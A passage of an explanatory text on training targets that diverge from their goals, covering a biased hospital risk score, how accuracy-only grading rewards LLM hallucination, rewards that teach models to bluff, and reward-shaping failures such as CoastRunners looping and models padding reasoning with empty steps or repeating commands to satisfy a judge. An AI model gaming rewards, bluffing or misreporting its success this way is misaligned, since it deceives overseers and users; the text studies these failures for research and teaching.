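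Health labels have problems too. Diagnosis codes exist mainly for billing and can be wrong, and people who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) gives the example of a model trained on age, race or ethnicity, and body mass index to predict whether a doctor had diagnosed a patient with diabetes. The model underestimated the risk of diabetes in every group, especially among Black, Asian and Hispanic patients.

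The same problem may affect the hospital study, where Black patients made fewer outpatient visits than white patients (4.3 a year against 4.9) despite being sicker. If some of their conditions went undiagnosed, the true gap in illness at a given score was larger than the recorded gap, and a model trained on recorded conditions would still understate their need. Simply counting conditions also gives an underactive thyroid the same weight as heart failure.

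None of the three targets measures how much a patient would benefit from extra appointments. Some very sick patients may gain little from them, while a patient with one badly controlled condition may gain a lot. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) uses the term "target variable bias" for the ways an available label can differ systematically from the outcome people care about.

Another option is to keep predicting cost and correct the result. *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (2019) found the same bias in models that use nationally representative US data to predict who will have high medical expenses. Simple bias-mitigation methods reduced the health gap between Black and white people in the top tenth of predictions. But a correction for race might not help other people whose spending understates their need, such as white patients who live far from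 a clinic.

### Later audits

Privacy law prevented Obermeyer and colleagues from releasing the patient records, so they published a synthetic dataset that imitates the records. Modenesi, Chen and colleagues used this dataset in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) to look for errors that an overall average would hide. They converted the cost-based score into a prediction of chronic illness, then grouped patient-years by the features that best predict illness.

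The score showed no detectable average error across the whole dataset, but it predicted too little illness for the sickest third of patient-years and too much for the rest. Black patients were over-represented in the sickest third, so they would have lost out even if the score had treated everyone in that third alike. There was also a gap between Black and white patients within that third. Synthetic data can't establish how large either effect was among the real patients.

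Other researchers have tried to detect a bad target before training a model on it. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* applies a tool called AEquity to the same three targets and reports that a sample of 1,024 records, about 3% of the data, was enough to identify the least biased one. The tool can compare only labels that someone has already collected.

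### US rules in 2026

According to LeadingAge's *HHS No Longer Enforcing Prohibition Against Gender Identity Discrimination*, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in certain health programmes, including those receiving federal money. A 2024 rule under that section bars discrimination through patient care decision tools. It also requires providers to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use these characteristics as inputs and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The cost algorithm used age and sex but not race, so a review of its inputs would not have revealed the racial bias that Obermeyer and colleagues found.

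A federal court struck down the 2024 rule's gender-identity provisions in October 2025. In June 2026, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2026) announced that the rule's core protections remained in effect.

A second route, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, has narrowed. It prohibits discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. In July 2026, HHS removed disparate-impact liability from its Title VI regulations, following a similar rule from the Department of Justice (2025). Disparate impact means that a practice harms one group more than another, whether or not anyone intended it. The cost algorithm is a clear example of unintended disparate impact, since its designers left out race and chose a target that seemed reasonable.

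Software developers will also have fewer duties to explain their tools. ONC, the federal office that certifies health software, published a rule on 28 October 2026 that takes effect on 28 December. According to the National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*, the rule no longer requires certified software to support and provide access to "source attributes", which are details of how a decision tool was developed and tested. It also removes the requirements on managing a tool's risks. Contracts and nondiscrimination law can still impose such duties, so a hospital that wants to know what a score was trained to predict may need to ask for this information in its contract.

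## Language models graded right or wrong on factual questions

Language models have a problem similar to that of the hospital's algorithm, which accurately predicted the wrong target. Developers first train a model to predict the next word of human writing, then choose between versions largely by how many test questions each gets right. Neither criterion does much to discourage the model from guessing confidently.

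Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three popular chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none declined to answer. Researchers call such plausible, confident falsehoods hallucinations. The group's *Nature* article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, traces them to the two criteria above. Three of its four authors work or have worked at OpenAI.

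### Why accurate next-word prediction produces false facts

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model reads a large body of text and gives a probability to every possible next word. Training minimises log loss on the word that came next. As with rain forecasts, a model does best by stating the true probabilities.

Suppose the model has to complete "Mia Holdner's birthday is" and has never read anything about her. If all 365 dates are equally likely, the best forecast gives each a probability of 1/365, for a log loss of 5.9. A model that put 90% of its probability on "unknown" and spread the rest evenly over the dates would have a loss of 8.2 whenever the text gave a date. If nearly all such sentences give one, training favours the even spread over dates.

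An even spread over all 365 dates is a perfectly calibrated forecast. But a chatbot writes by drawing words from its forecast, so the user sees a single date, which is wrong 364 times out of 365. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an earlier version of the article, reports that a leading open model was asked three times for Kalai's birthday and told each time to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

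### Generating valid text is harder than recognising it

Kalai and colleagues generalise the birthday example by comparing two tasks, writing valid text and recognising it. They imagine a test in which half the examples are valid texts from the same source as the training data, and half are errors picked at random from all the plausible false texts. Any language model can take this test, because it gives every text a probability. If there are |*E*| possible errors, we label a text valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|. With |*V*| for the number of valid texts, they prove that

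generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the model gives to the texts above the cut-off and the share of real text they make up.

The factor of 2 comes from the half-and-half test. The model generates each false text above the cut-off with probability greater than 1/|*E*|, but that text makes up only 1/(2|*E*|) of the test. It therefore adds at least twice as much to the generation error as to the classification error.

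Valid texts below the cut-off have the same effect for a different reason. The model gives each of them at most 1/|*E*|, so together they get at most |*V*|/|*E*|. But a calibrated model gives the texts below the cut-off the same total probability as they have in reality, so nearly all the probability that the valid ones should have had must go to false ones. The test also contains valid texts at only half their real frequency.

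For Mia Holdner's birthday, every date has a probability of 1/365, just under the cut-off of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all. Its error rate is 50% because it wrongly rejects the true date, which carries half the weight in the test. The formula then gives a generation error of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%, which matches the actual figure of 364/365 to two decimal places.

The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors. Real text contains many, so Kalai and colleagues expect real models to do worse. The bound is also informative only if wrong answers greatly outnumber right ones and δ is small. Pretraining keeps δ small because a nonzero δ means that a simple adjustment to the model would lower the loss. The adjustment multiplies the probability of every text above the cut-off by a factor *s*, then rescales all probabilities to sum to 1. At *s* = 1, the slope of the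 log loss with respect to *s* has size δ. If δ is not zero, a slight change in *s* lowers the loss, so a model flexible enough to make that change has not yet reached a minimum.

A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, but it doesn't contradict the theorem because it is poorly calibrated in the theorem's sense (its δ is large). The result therefore applies to models straight after pretraining. Later training can reduce hallucinations only by giving up this kind of calibration or by improving the classifier.

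### Facts that appear only once

Some errors would disappear with a better model. For example, language models process text in chunks of several letters, which makes counting letters difficult. Errors about birthdays are different because no pattern connects a name to a date, so a model can only memorise those in its training data.

Kalai and colleagues adapt an estimator devised by Alan Turing to work out how many birthdays a model hasn't seen in training. The chance that the next observation will be new is roughly the share of past observations that occurred exactly once. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, about 20% of the birthdays that come up later will be new to the model. A calibrated model has to guess these, so it should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday questions.

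The full statement has some correction terms. Let *u* be the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, *m* the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and *N* the number of training examples. With probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ *u* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

With *u* = 20%, *m* = 364 and δ = 0, the guaranteed minimum is about 18% for 100 million examples and about 8% for one million.

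Kalai and colleagues prove this in the article's supplement. The training data contain no information about the unseen birthdays, so we can treat the true dates as if they were drawn at random after training. No classifier can then do better than a coin flip on them. The supplement also describes a calibrated learner that memorises every fact it has read and guesses the rest, with an error rate of about 20% in this example. So a model can learn facts that appear only once. The number of these facts matters because it indicates how many facts are missing from the training data.

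This result assumes that each fact is random, unrelated to the others and always written the same way. Those assumptions fit birthdays in obituaries better than most knowledge. The result explains why models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, since every capital appears many times in the training data. It does not explain invented references to books and articles, because publications tend to be mentioned repeatedly. Kalai and colleagues suggest that models make those errors because they store titles poorly.

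### Why right-or-wrong grading favours guessing

Developers can train a model after pretraining to decline questions it can't answer. OpenAI's research summary *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives this as a reason hallucinations aren't inevitable. It adds that accuracy will never reach 100%, since some questions have no answer that anyone could find. Whether developers want such a model depends on how they score it.

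Suppose the model's best guess has probability *p* of being right. Under right-or-wrong grading, a right answer earns 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. Guessing earns *p* on average, so it beats abstaining however small *p* is. If a wrong answer instead costs *L*, guessing earns *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) on average. This is above zero only when

*p* > *L*/(1 + *L*)

| Penalty *L* | Answer only if confidence exceeds | Average score of a 60% guess | Average score of an 80% guess |
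|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 | −1.00 |

The rule dates to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on when a recognition system should decline to decide. It follows from the same reasoning as the pneumonia threshold. Penalizing wrong answers by *L* leads to the same choices as giving *L*/(1 + *L*) credit for abstaining, so a penalty of 3 is equivalent to 75% credit for "I don't know".

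Penalizing wrong answers can change which model scores higher. Kalai and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the other 63.2%. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and declined only 2.6%. It was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini but made nearly four times as many errors. With a penalty of one point per wrong answer, GPT-5-mini would average −0.05 points per question and o4-mini −0.56.

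### Benchmarks as training objectives

Developers use scores on benchmarks such as SimpleQA to choose data, architectures and training methods, and to decide which version of a model to release. Over many rounds, keeping whatever scores best has much the same effect as training on the score directly. If a new method removes half of a model's false answers but also a few lucky guesses, accuracy falls and the developer has a reason to reject it.

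Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards, mostly as they stood in June 2025. Nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to rate answers to real users' questions on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a response that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4 points and a fair one with factual errors gets 5 or 6, so a flawed guess could score higher than "I don't know". Adding a separate test for hallucinations may change little while most of the scores that developers compete on still favour guessing.

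### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose keeping the existing benchmarks but telling the model how its answers will be scored. They call this an open rubric. A question might end with a note that a wrong answer loses 1 point, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. If wrong answers carry no penalty, the model is instructed to make its best guess.

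They tested the idea in February 2026 on four leading models, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They compared each model's ordinary answers with those from a simple consistency check, in which the model answered twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. The table shows the results for questions asked without any mention of scoring. The shares of wrong and missing answers are calculated from the published scores with and without a penalty, so they may be off by about a percentage point.

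| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers, but it lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would have rejected it.

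With an open rubric, the check improved every model's score at every penalty. At a stated penalty of 1, for example, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.46 to 0.55. Stating the rules changed how the models answered even without the check. Claude Opus 4.5 went from answering 37% of questions correctly to 46% when the question told it to guess, so its ordinary accuracy understated how much it could answer.

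At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative scores without the check, whereas declining every question would have scored zero. With a penalty of 3, a negative score means that fewer than three in four of the answers a model gave were right, although the question included an instruction to answer only when more than 75% sure. Models abstained more as the penalty rose in all but one of the comparisons, but not enough.

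The case for open rubrics is weaker at a penalty of zero. Abstaining makes no sense there, so the experiment replaced the consistency check with a procedure in which the model picked the better of its two answers. This raised accuracy by only one or two percentage points and took extra computation. The experiment tested whether a developer choosing by score would adopt the check. Because it did not train any models, it leaves open whether models developed under open rubrics would hallucinate less.

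### Rewards for stated confidence

Developers can also change the reward during training. Many language models learn to solve problems through reinforcement learning that pays 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, report that this makes calibration worse, because a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. In their method, the model reasons about the question, then gives an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. The reward subtracts a Brier score from the usual mark:

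reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one with 90% confidence earns −0.81. A wrong answer with 10% confidence loses only 0.01.

If an answer has probability *p* of being right, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence of *p*, which gives *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². This rises with *p*, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

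Log loss is also proper, but it would not work here. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a model could avoid the penalty by deliberately giving wrong answers with almost no confidence. A wrong answer with 0% confidence would score 0, while an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would average 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. Any honest answer less than about 65% likely to be right would score worse on average than a deliberate mistake. With the Brier term, the honest 50% answer averages 0.25.

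Damani and colleagues found that their reward substantially improved calibration across a range of datasets while keeping accuracy high, including on kinds of question not in the training data. It also did better than training a separate classifier to assign confidence afterwards.

The method gives users a confidence level to which they can apply their own threshold, but it doesn't teach a model to abstain, since even a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores slightly above zero on average. Kalai and colleagues point out that some users ignore warnings of low confidence, and that a model could be wrong every time and still be perfectly calibrated if it always stated 0% confidence. They think it would often be better to withhold low-confidence answers.

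### When rewards teach a model to bluff

Penalties and confidence rewards change which answer pays best, but a training run may not end up there. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied rewards that pay for a claim nobody has checked. Suppose a model has to say whether a program is correct. If it answers "correct", it earns *b* without a check. If it answers "buggy", it has to supply an input on which the program fails, and earns *r* only if a checker confirms the failure. When the program does have a bug, "correct" is a bluff that always pays. The honest answer pays *r* with probability *p*, the model's success rate at finding such inputs. Honesty should therefore survive training if

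*pr*/*b* > 1

This is the abstention threshold with the roles reversed, because the safe payment now goes to the false answer.

The researchers ran most of their tests on logic puzzles, in which a model with 3 billion parameters had to decide whether a statement followed from a set of rules. The model earned *b* for claiming without proof that the statement followed, and *r* for validly demonstrating that it did not. They measured honesty as the share of unprovable statements that the model called unprovable. They also tested two small coding models and one model that answered school mathematics problems. Across all seven combinations of model and task, no run with *pr*/*b* above 1 ended with honesty at 20% or less, which they defined as collapse.

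Just below the threshold, the outcome depended on whether the model could improve in time. Bottman and Oblomkov compared the checker with a lottery that rewarded the honest answer at random, with probability equal to the model's initial success rate. Both gave the same expected reward at the start, but only the checker's reward increased as the model's demonstrations got better. At *pr*/*b* = 0.95, honesty fell in all four runs with the checker, then recovered to 68–85% as the success rate rose, but it collapsed in all four lottery runs. Across nine matched pairs below the threshold, five runs with the checker stayed honest and two were undecided, while every lottery run collapsed.

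Just above the threshold, in runs at 1.07 and 1.25, honesty fell from 99% to between 84% and 94%, then climbed back to 94–98%. The initial drop occurs because the model correctly learns to say that the statement follows from the rules on puzzles where this is true. This tendency then spills over to the puzzles where the statement is false. Bottman and Oblomkov derive a stricter condition for honesty to rise at a given step, *pr*/*b* > 1 + κ, where κ measures the spillover and *p* is now a weighted average of current success rates. κ shrinks as the model's answers to the puzzles with provable statements stabilize.

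Rewarding the honest answer too heavily causes the opposite error. At *pr*/*b* = 3, the two coding models learned to report too many bugs and called only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct, down from 80% and 74% before training.

One way to train at a low ratio is to start with a higher one. On the harder puzzles, models trained from the start at 0.92 fell to 4–15% honesty and ended at 20–47%. When training first rewarded only valid proofs and demonstrations, then switched to the 0.92 ratio, honesty stayed at 67% or above in all three runs. By the time of the switch, the model's success rate had risen enough to put it above the threshold.

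Training had changed what the collapsed models reported, but they could still tell the two kinds of puzzle apart. A simple classifier that the researchers had fitted to the original model's internal activity still ranked provable statements above unprovable ones in 92–99% of pairs when applied to the collapsed models. However, the models were small, with at most 3.8 billion parameters, and many of the measured thresholds rest on single runs.

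### Objections to penalising errors

A penalty can make a model abstain too much. In their mathematics experiment, Bottman and Oblomkov gave 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. The model was right on 70% of the problems it answered, so the break-even penalty was 0.70/0.30, or about 2.3. In the one run with a penalty of about 3, the model kept answering. In both runs with a penalty of about 9, it ended up answering at most 3% of the problems. It presumably declined some easy problems that it would almost always have got right. In the logic puzzles, an update on one problem initially shifted the verdict on all the others by nearly as much, and something similar may have happened here.

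Open rubrics can show whether a model is too cautious, because the same model can answer the questions again with no penalty for errors. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to guess, the share of questions it declined fell from 63.2% to 1.5%. The share it got right rose by only 5.8 percentage points, while the share it got wrong rose by 55.9, so most of its earlier refusals had been justified.

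The size of the penalty is also arbitrary. Inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the load limit of a lift. OpenAI's guidelines for its models only rank a right answer first, no answer second and a wrong answer last. Testing at several stated penalties avoids having to choose one, but users rarely state a penalty in their questions, and a model that follows stated rules well may still misjudge the stakes without them. Kalai and colleagues accept this limitation. They also accept that sorting answers into right, wrong and missing leaves no place for a reply such as "I would guess".

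Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, objects that a threshold ignores where a model's doubt goes. Suppose two models each give 40% to the right option in a multiple-choice question. One spreads 59% over the wrong options and gives 1% to "I don't know", while the other gives 21% to the wrong options and 39% to "I don't know". Burns considers the second more trustworthy and proposes a score that separates them:

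score = (probability of the right option − total for the wrong options) × (1 − probability of "I don't know")

The first model scores −0.19 and the second +0.12. Burns applied the score to six small models on 12 benchmarks, and on half of the benchmarks every model's average was negative. The highest average was 0.19, from a model with 67.8% accuracy on that benchmark.

Burns's score is deliberately not a proper scoring rule, so training a model on it would reward the overconfidence it was designed to expose. Suppose a model's evidence favours option A over option B by 60% to 40%. Stating those probabilities earns 0.04 on average, while claiming to be certain of A earns 0.20.

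## A boat race, a bicycle and rewards for partial progress

A language model that answers factual questions gets a score after every answer. In a long task, such as steering a boat round a course or playing NetHack, an untrained system rewarded only for finishing may never earn a reward. Designers can also reward progress along the way, which usually teaches the system faster but lets it collect rewards without finishing.

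A reward is sparse if it arrives only when the task is complete. Reward shaping adds rewards for partial progress. The idea comes from animal training. In *Shaping*, Parr (2024) uses the example of teaching a dog to fetch slippers. The trainer first rewards the dog for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up.

Suppose a course takes 20 moves, each move offers three choices of which only one is right, and any wrong choice ends the attempt. A beginner that steers its boat at random will finish about once in 3.5 billion attempts.

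### The boat that stayed in the lagoon

Jack Clark and Dario Amodei trained an agent, a system that learns by acting, to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, and described the result in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for getting round the course. Clark and Amodei assumed a high score would go with a good race and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

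The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as the targets reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored 20% higher on average than human players, and higher than a boat could by completing the course normally.

Learning and measurement both worked here, since the boat did hit the targets. The fault was in what the game rewarded, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 65* lists the case as a specification problem. Awarding points for targets may work well enough for human players, who already want to win the race.

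Clark and Amodei suggested training the agent to imitate people, nearly all of whom would try to finish the race, or having people judge some of its attempts. They also suggested training it on many similar games, so that it could infer that finishing a race usually matters. They noted that such inferences can be wrong, since an agent that has played many games with a small penalty for leaving the road might conclude that leaving the road is never serious.

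### The bicycle that rode in circles

The boat's reward came from the game, but Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) designed their own for *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. Their agent had to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode round the starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, according to their account, which Klassen (2016) quotes in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

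A bicycle riding in a circle with a 30-metre radius gets about 60 metres closer to a distant goal, then moves 60 metres away again. If it earns 1 for each metre closer and there is no penalty for moving away, it earns about 60 every lap and ends up where it started.

An invented race shows how easily a loop can outbid the finish. Suppose finishing earns 100, the finish is 20 steps away, and the discount factor is 0.99. The finish is then worth 100 × 0.99^20, or about 82. A loop of targets near the start pays 3 a step for as long as the boat keeps circling, which is worth

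3 + 3 × 0.99 + 3 × 0.99² + … = 3/(1 − 0.99) = 300

Circling earns more than finishing if the loop gives more than about 0.82 reward per step. Raising the reward for finishing to 367 would be just enough to make finishing the better choice on this course, but circling would win again on a longer course or with a loop that gave more reward per step. A time limit of 100 steps wouldn't help much either, because the boat would earn the most, a total of 202, by circling for 80 steps and then finishing.

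### Paying for progress without changing the goal

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged. Their method starts with a potential, written Φ, which gives a number to every state. A state is a full description of the agent's situation, such as the boat's position and speed, and designers normally give higher numbers to states closer to success. When the agent moves from state *s* to state *s*′, it receives its ordinary reward plus

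bonus = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

where γ is the discount factor. Roughly, the agent earns a bonus for moving to a better state and pays it back if it returns.

If the agent passes through states *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, its discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + γ²[γΦ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₂)] + …

The γΦ(*s*₁) in the first bracket cancels with the −γΦ(*s*₁) that comes from the second. The same happens at every later state, so after *T* steps only two terms remain:

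γ^*T* Φ(*s*_*T*) − Φ(*s*₀)

If the agent never stops, the first of these terms shrinks to zero, provided the potential stays within fixed limits. If the attempt ends, the term is zero because the designers set the potential of the final state to zero. Either way, the total is −Φ(*s*₀), which depends only on where the agent started.

The cancellation happens in every possible run, even when chance affects where the agent's moves take it. The bonuses therefore change every policy's expected total by the same amount, so the best policy is still the best. Klassen points out that near-optimal policies also remain near-optimal.

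In the invented race, let the potential be −3 times the number of steps left to the finish. The potential starts at −60, so the bonuses total 60 whatever the boat does.

| What the boat does | Reward for finishing only | With 3 a step for looping | With potential-based bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes in 20 steps | 82 | 82 | 142 |
| Circles for 80 steps, then finishes | 37 | 202 | 97 |
| Circles for ever | 0 | 300 | 60 |

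The boat gets a bonus of 3.57 if its first move is towards the finish and a penalty of 2.37 if it goes the opposite way, so it gets useful feedback at once. A boat that never leaves the start still gets 0.6 a step, which adds up to 60 over time. But every other boat gets the same 60, so finishing directly keeps its lead of 82 over circling forever.

The bicycle's reward needs the same fix. If moving a metre away from the goal subtracts as much reward as moving a metre closer adds, a full lap earns nothing overall without discounting.

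Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other change apart from rescaling all the rewards can make the best policy worse at the original task, unless the designers know more about the environment. They trace some well-known shaping failures to bonuses that don't come from a potential.

The ideal potential for a state would be the highest total reward the agent can expect from there. Klassen notes that learning would be easy with that potential, but anyone who knew these values would already have solved the task. Designers therefore estimate them. In one of the 1999 experiments, an agent on a grid lost 1 point per step, and its moves went in the intended direction at least 80% of the time. The researchers estimated the number of steps remaining by dividing the distance to the goal by 0.8, and used the negative of that number as the potential.

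Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* explains the result another way. Many reinforcement learning methods keep a running estimate of how much reward each action will lead to. Wiewiora proved that, for several of these methods, giving potential-based bonuses produces the same updates as adding the potential to the initial estimates. The bonuses therefore give the agent a head start without changing its goal.

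### Limits of the guarantee

The theorem says that a potential-based bonus preserves the optimal policy of the original reward, whatever that reward is. In CoastRunners, the original reward was points for hitting targets, so a potential-based bonus for progress round the course would not have made finishing any more attractive relative to staying in the lagoon. The designers would have had to replace the points for targets with a reward for finishing before adding the bonus. Even then, if a camera or position sensor was used to detect when the boat had finished, the bonus would equally preserve an optimal policy that fooled the sensor.

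A poor potential can also make learning slower than using no potential. Suppose a course leads away from the finish before turning back, and the potential is based on straight-line distance to the finish. The agent is then penalized for its first correct moves and may spend most of its training at the nearest dead end. Training may fail to find the best policy, even though the potential hasn't changed which policy is best.

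If an attempt ends at a time limit, the final potential has to count as zero, as it does when the agent reaches the finish. Otherwise the total bonus depends on where the agent was when time ran out.

Many designers do without the guarantee. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* observes that most successes in robot learning used simpler shaping rewards, which could in principle change the best policy. The studies that found faster learning with potentials had mostly used grid worlds and other small problems.

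### Reward functions written by language models

Designers now also ask language models to write the shaping rewards. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a description of a task, and the model wrote a short program to compute the reward. They then trained an agent on that reward, usually ten times from different random starting points. In one task, DoorKey-8×8, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a small grid.

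One of the generated programs gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles to collect these rewards and completed the task only about 5% of the time. Each reward is small, but at the study's discount factor of 0.99 they can add up to 2 over a long run.

To catch such cases, the researchers trained the agent briefly and checked whether it earned a high reward while rarely succeeding. They sent the results and any warnings back to Claude, which could revise its program up to three times. The table gives the agents' success rates at the end of training.

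| Task | Reward at the goal only | Claude's first program | Claude's revised program | Program written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

The 58.3% average for Claude's first programs in DoorKey-8×8 has a standard deviation of 47 points, so most runs must have succeeded either nearly always or hardly ever. Shaping also hurt performance on LavaGap and FourRooms, where agents without it already reached the goal fairly often.

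It isn't clear that diagnosing each program's fault produced the impressive results on the two key-finding tasks, because Claude's instructions for the revisions also listed common mistakes in reward design. Success on KeyCorridor was 11.5% without the list or the specific warnings, and 70.7% with the list alone. The check for high reward with little success also raised false alarms. In a small test with three runs, success on KeyCorridor rose from 71% to 100% when the check was removed.

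In a stricter comparison, the first program was also written using the list and a full description of the task's controls. The researchers tried three language models on two tasks, and the difference between the first and revised programs was not statistically significant in any of the six cases after correction for multiple comparisons. The study is better evidence that generated rewards still produce loops than that automatic diagnosis fixes them.

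None of these programs had to be potential-based. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) takes the safer course of using a potential, which it gets from a model that reads images and text. If the model misjudges a state, learning may suffer, but the best policy stays the same. Earlier researchers had derived potentials from demonstrations or from formal descriptions of the sequence of goals an agent must reach.

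### Rewards for steps of reasoning

A language model that solves mathematical problems also receives a sparse reward if only its final answer is scored. Developers can add a process reward model, a second model that scores each step of the reasoning. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if the scoring model rewards steps for looking plausible, training may teach the language model to sound right while becoming less reliable.

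Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, found that a model padded its answers to collect reward, much as the boat repeated its laps. They trained a small model on mathematical problems with a reward for correct answers plus a score for each step. It was less accurate than the same model rewarded only for correct answers. It had learned to append many empty steps, some of them a single word or an emoji. In one example, the model that scored the steps gave useful ones between 0.93 and 0.98, and gave 0.13 to a step containing only the word "nothing". Because even empty steps scored above zero, adding more of them increased the reward, and the whole answer earned 146.42.

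Gao and colleagues tested two fixes. "Clip" subtracts a threshold from each score and caps the result at zero, so a step's reward is never positive. "Delta" uses the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps as the reward. Most of these terms cancel when added up, much as they do with potential-based bonuses, so the total stays bounded however long the answer gets. Both fixes made training more stable across a range of models.

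In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) blame adding up the step scores. Suppose an answer has two planning steps that score 0.8 each, followed by a wrong calculation that scores −0.5. The first planning step gets credit for its own score and all later ones, 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.5 = 1.1, while the calculation gets −0.5. Training therefore favours planning and discourages any attempt at a solution. In the paper's experiments, models learned to "think" without solving the problem, and training collapsed almost at once.

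Their remedy judges an answer by its worst step. In the example, all three steps now get −0.5, and more planning can't raise that. Models trained this way on step scores alone did about as well as models rewarded for correct answers, after 30% as many training steps. The researchers got their best model by adding a small share of rewards for correct answers.

Gaming continued in other forms. Cheng and colleagues also saw answers shrink to a single step or none. In some runs, the program that checked final answers accepted long, highly repetitive answers as correct, and training then collapsed within five updates.

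Partial credit for format can be gamed even without a process model. Developers sometimes give a small reward for a correctly formatted answer, even if it is wrong. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) shows mathematically that this invites gaming on problems where the model can easily format an answer but rarely gets it right.

Group relative policy optimization makes the problem worse. Suppose a model writes eight wrong answers, and two of them earn 0.1 for their format. Because the method divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, those two get an advantage of +1.73, the same as if they had been correct and earned 1.

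Designers of agents that carry out long tasks on a computer now build in defences against this kind of gaming. In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) trained models to repair software and do other work by typing commands. An attempt earns 1 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails. Each stage of the agent's plan, such as finding the cause of a fault, adds 0.5 in a successful attempt or 0.2 in a failed one if it meets its requirements, and subtracts the same amount if it doesn't. A step in a failed attempt can therefore earn at most −0.8, while a step in a successful one earns at least 0.5 unless it incurs a penalty.

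A language model judges some of the stages. The researchers warn that an agent expected to make repeated attempts at a repair could satisfy the judge by running the same test command several times. They added automatic checks that penalise repeated or pointless commands and never give a positive reward, so an agent can't gain from them. They say this largely prevents the most common tricks. Their larger model completed 77.3% of the tasks in TerminalBench-2.1, a test of command-line work.

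The small weight on stage rewards offers less protection when every attempt at a task fails, which is one of the situations the researchers use them for. All the attempts have the same outcome reward, so their total rewards differ only because of the stage rewards and penalties. Dividing by the standard deviation then cancels the small weight, as it does with the format bonus. What the agent learns on the hardest tasks therefore depends heavily on whether the judge can tell a real repair attempt from a repeated command.

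## Robot arms and the check that a task is done

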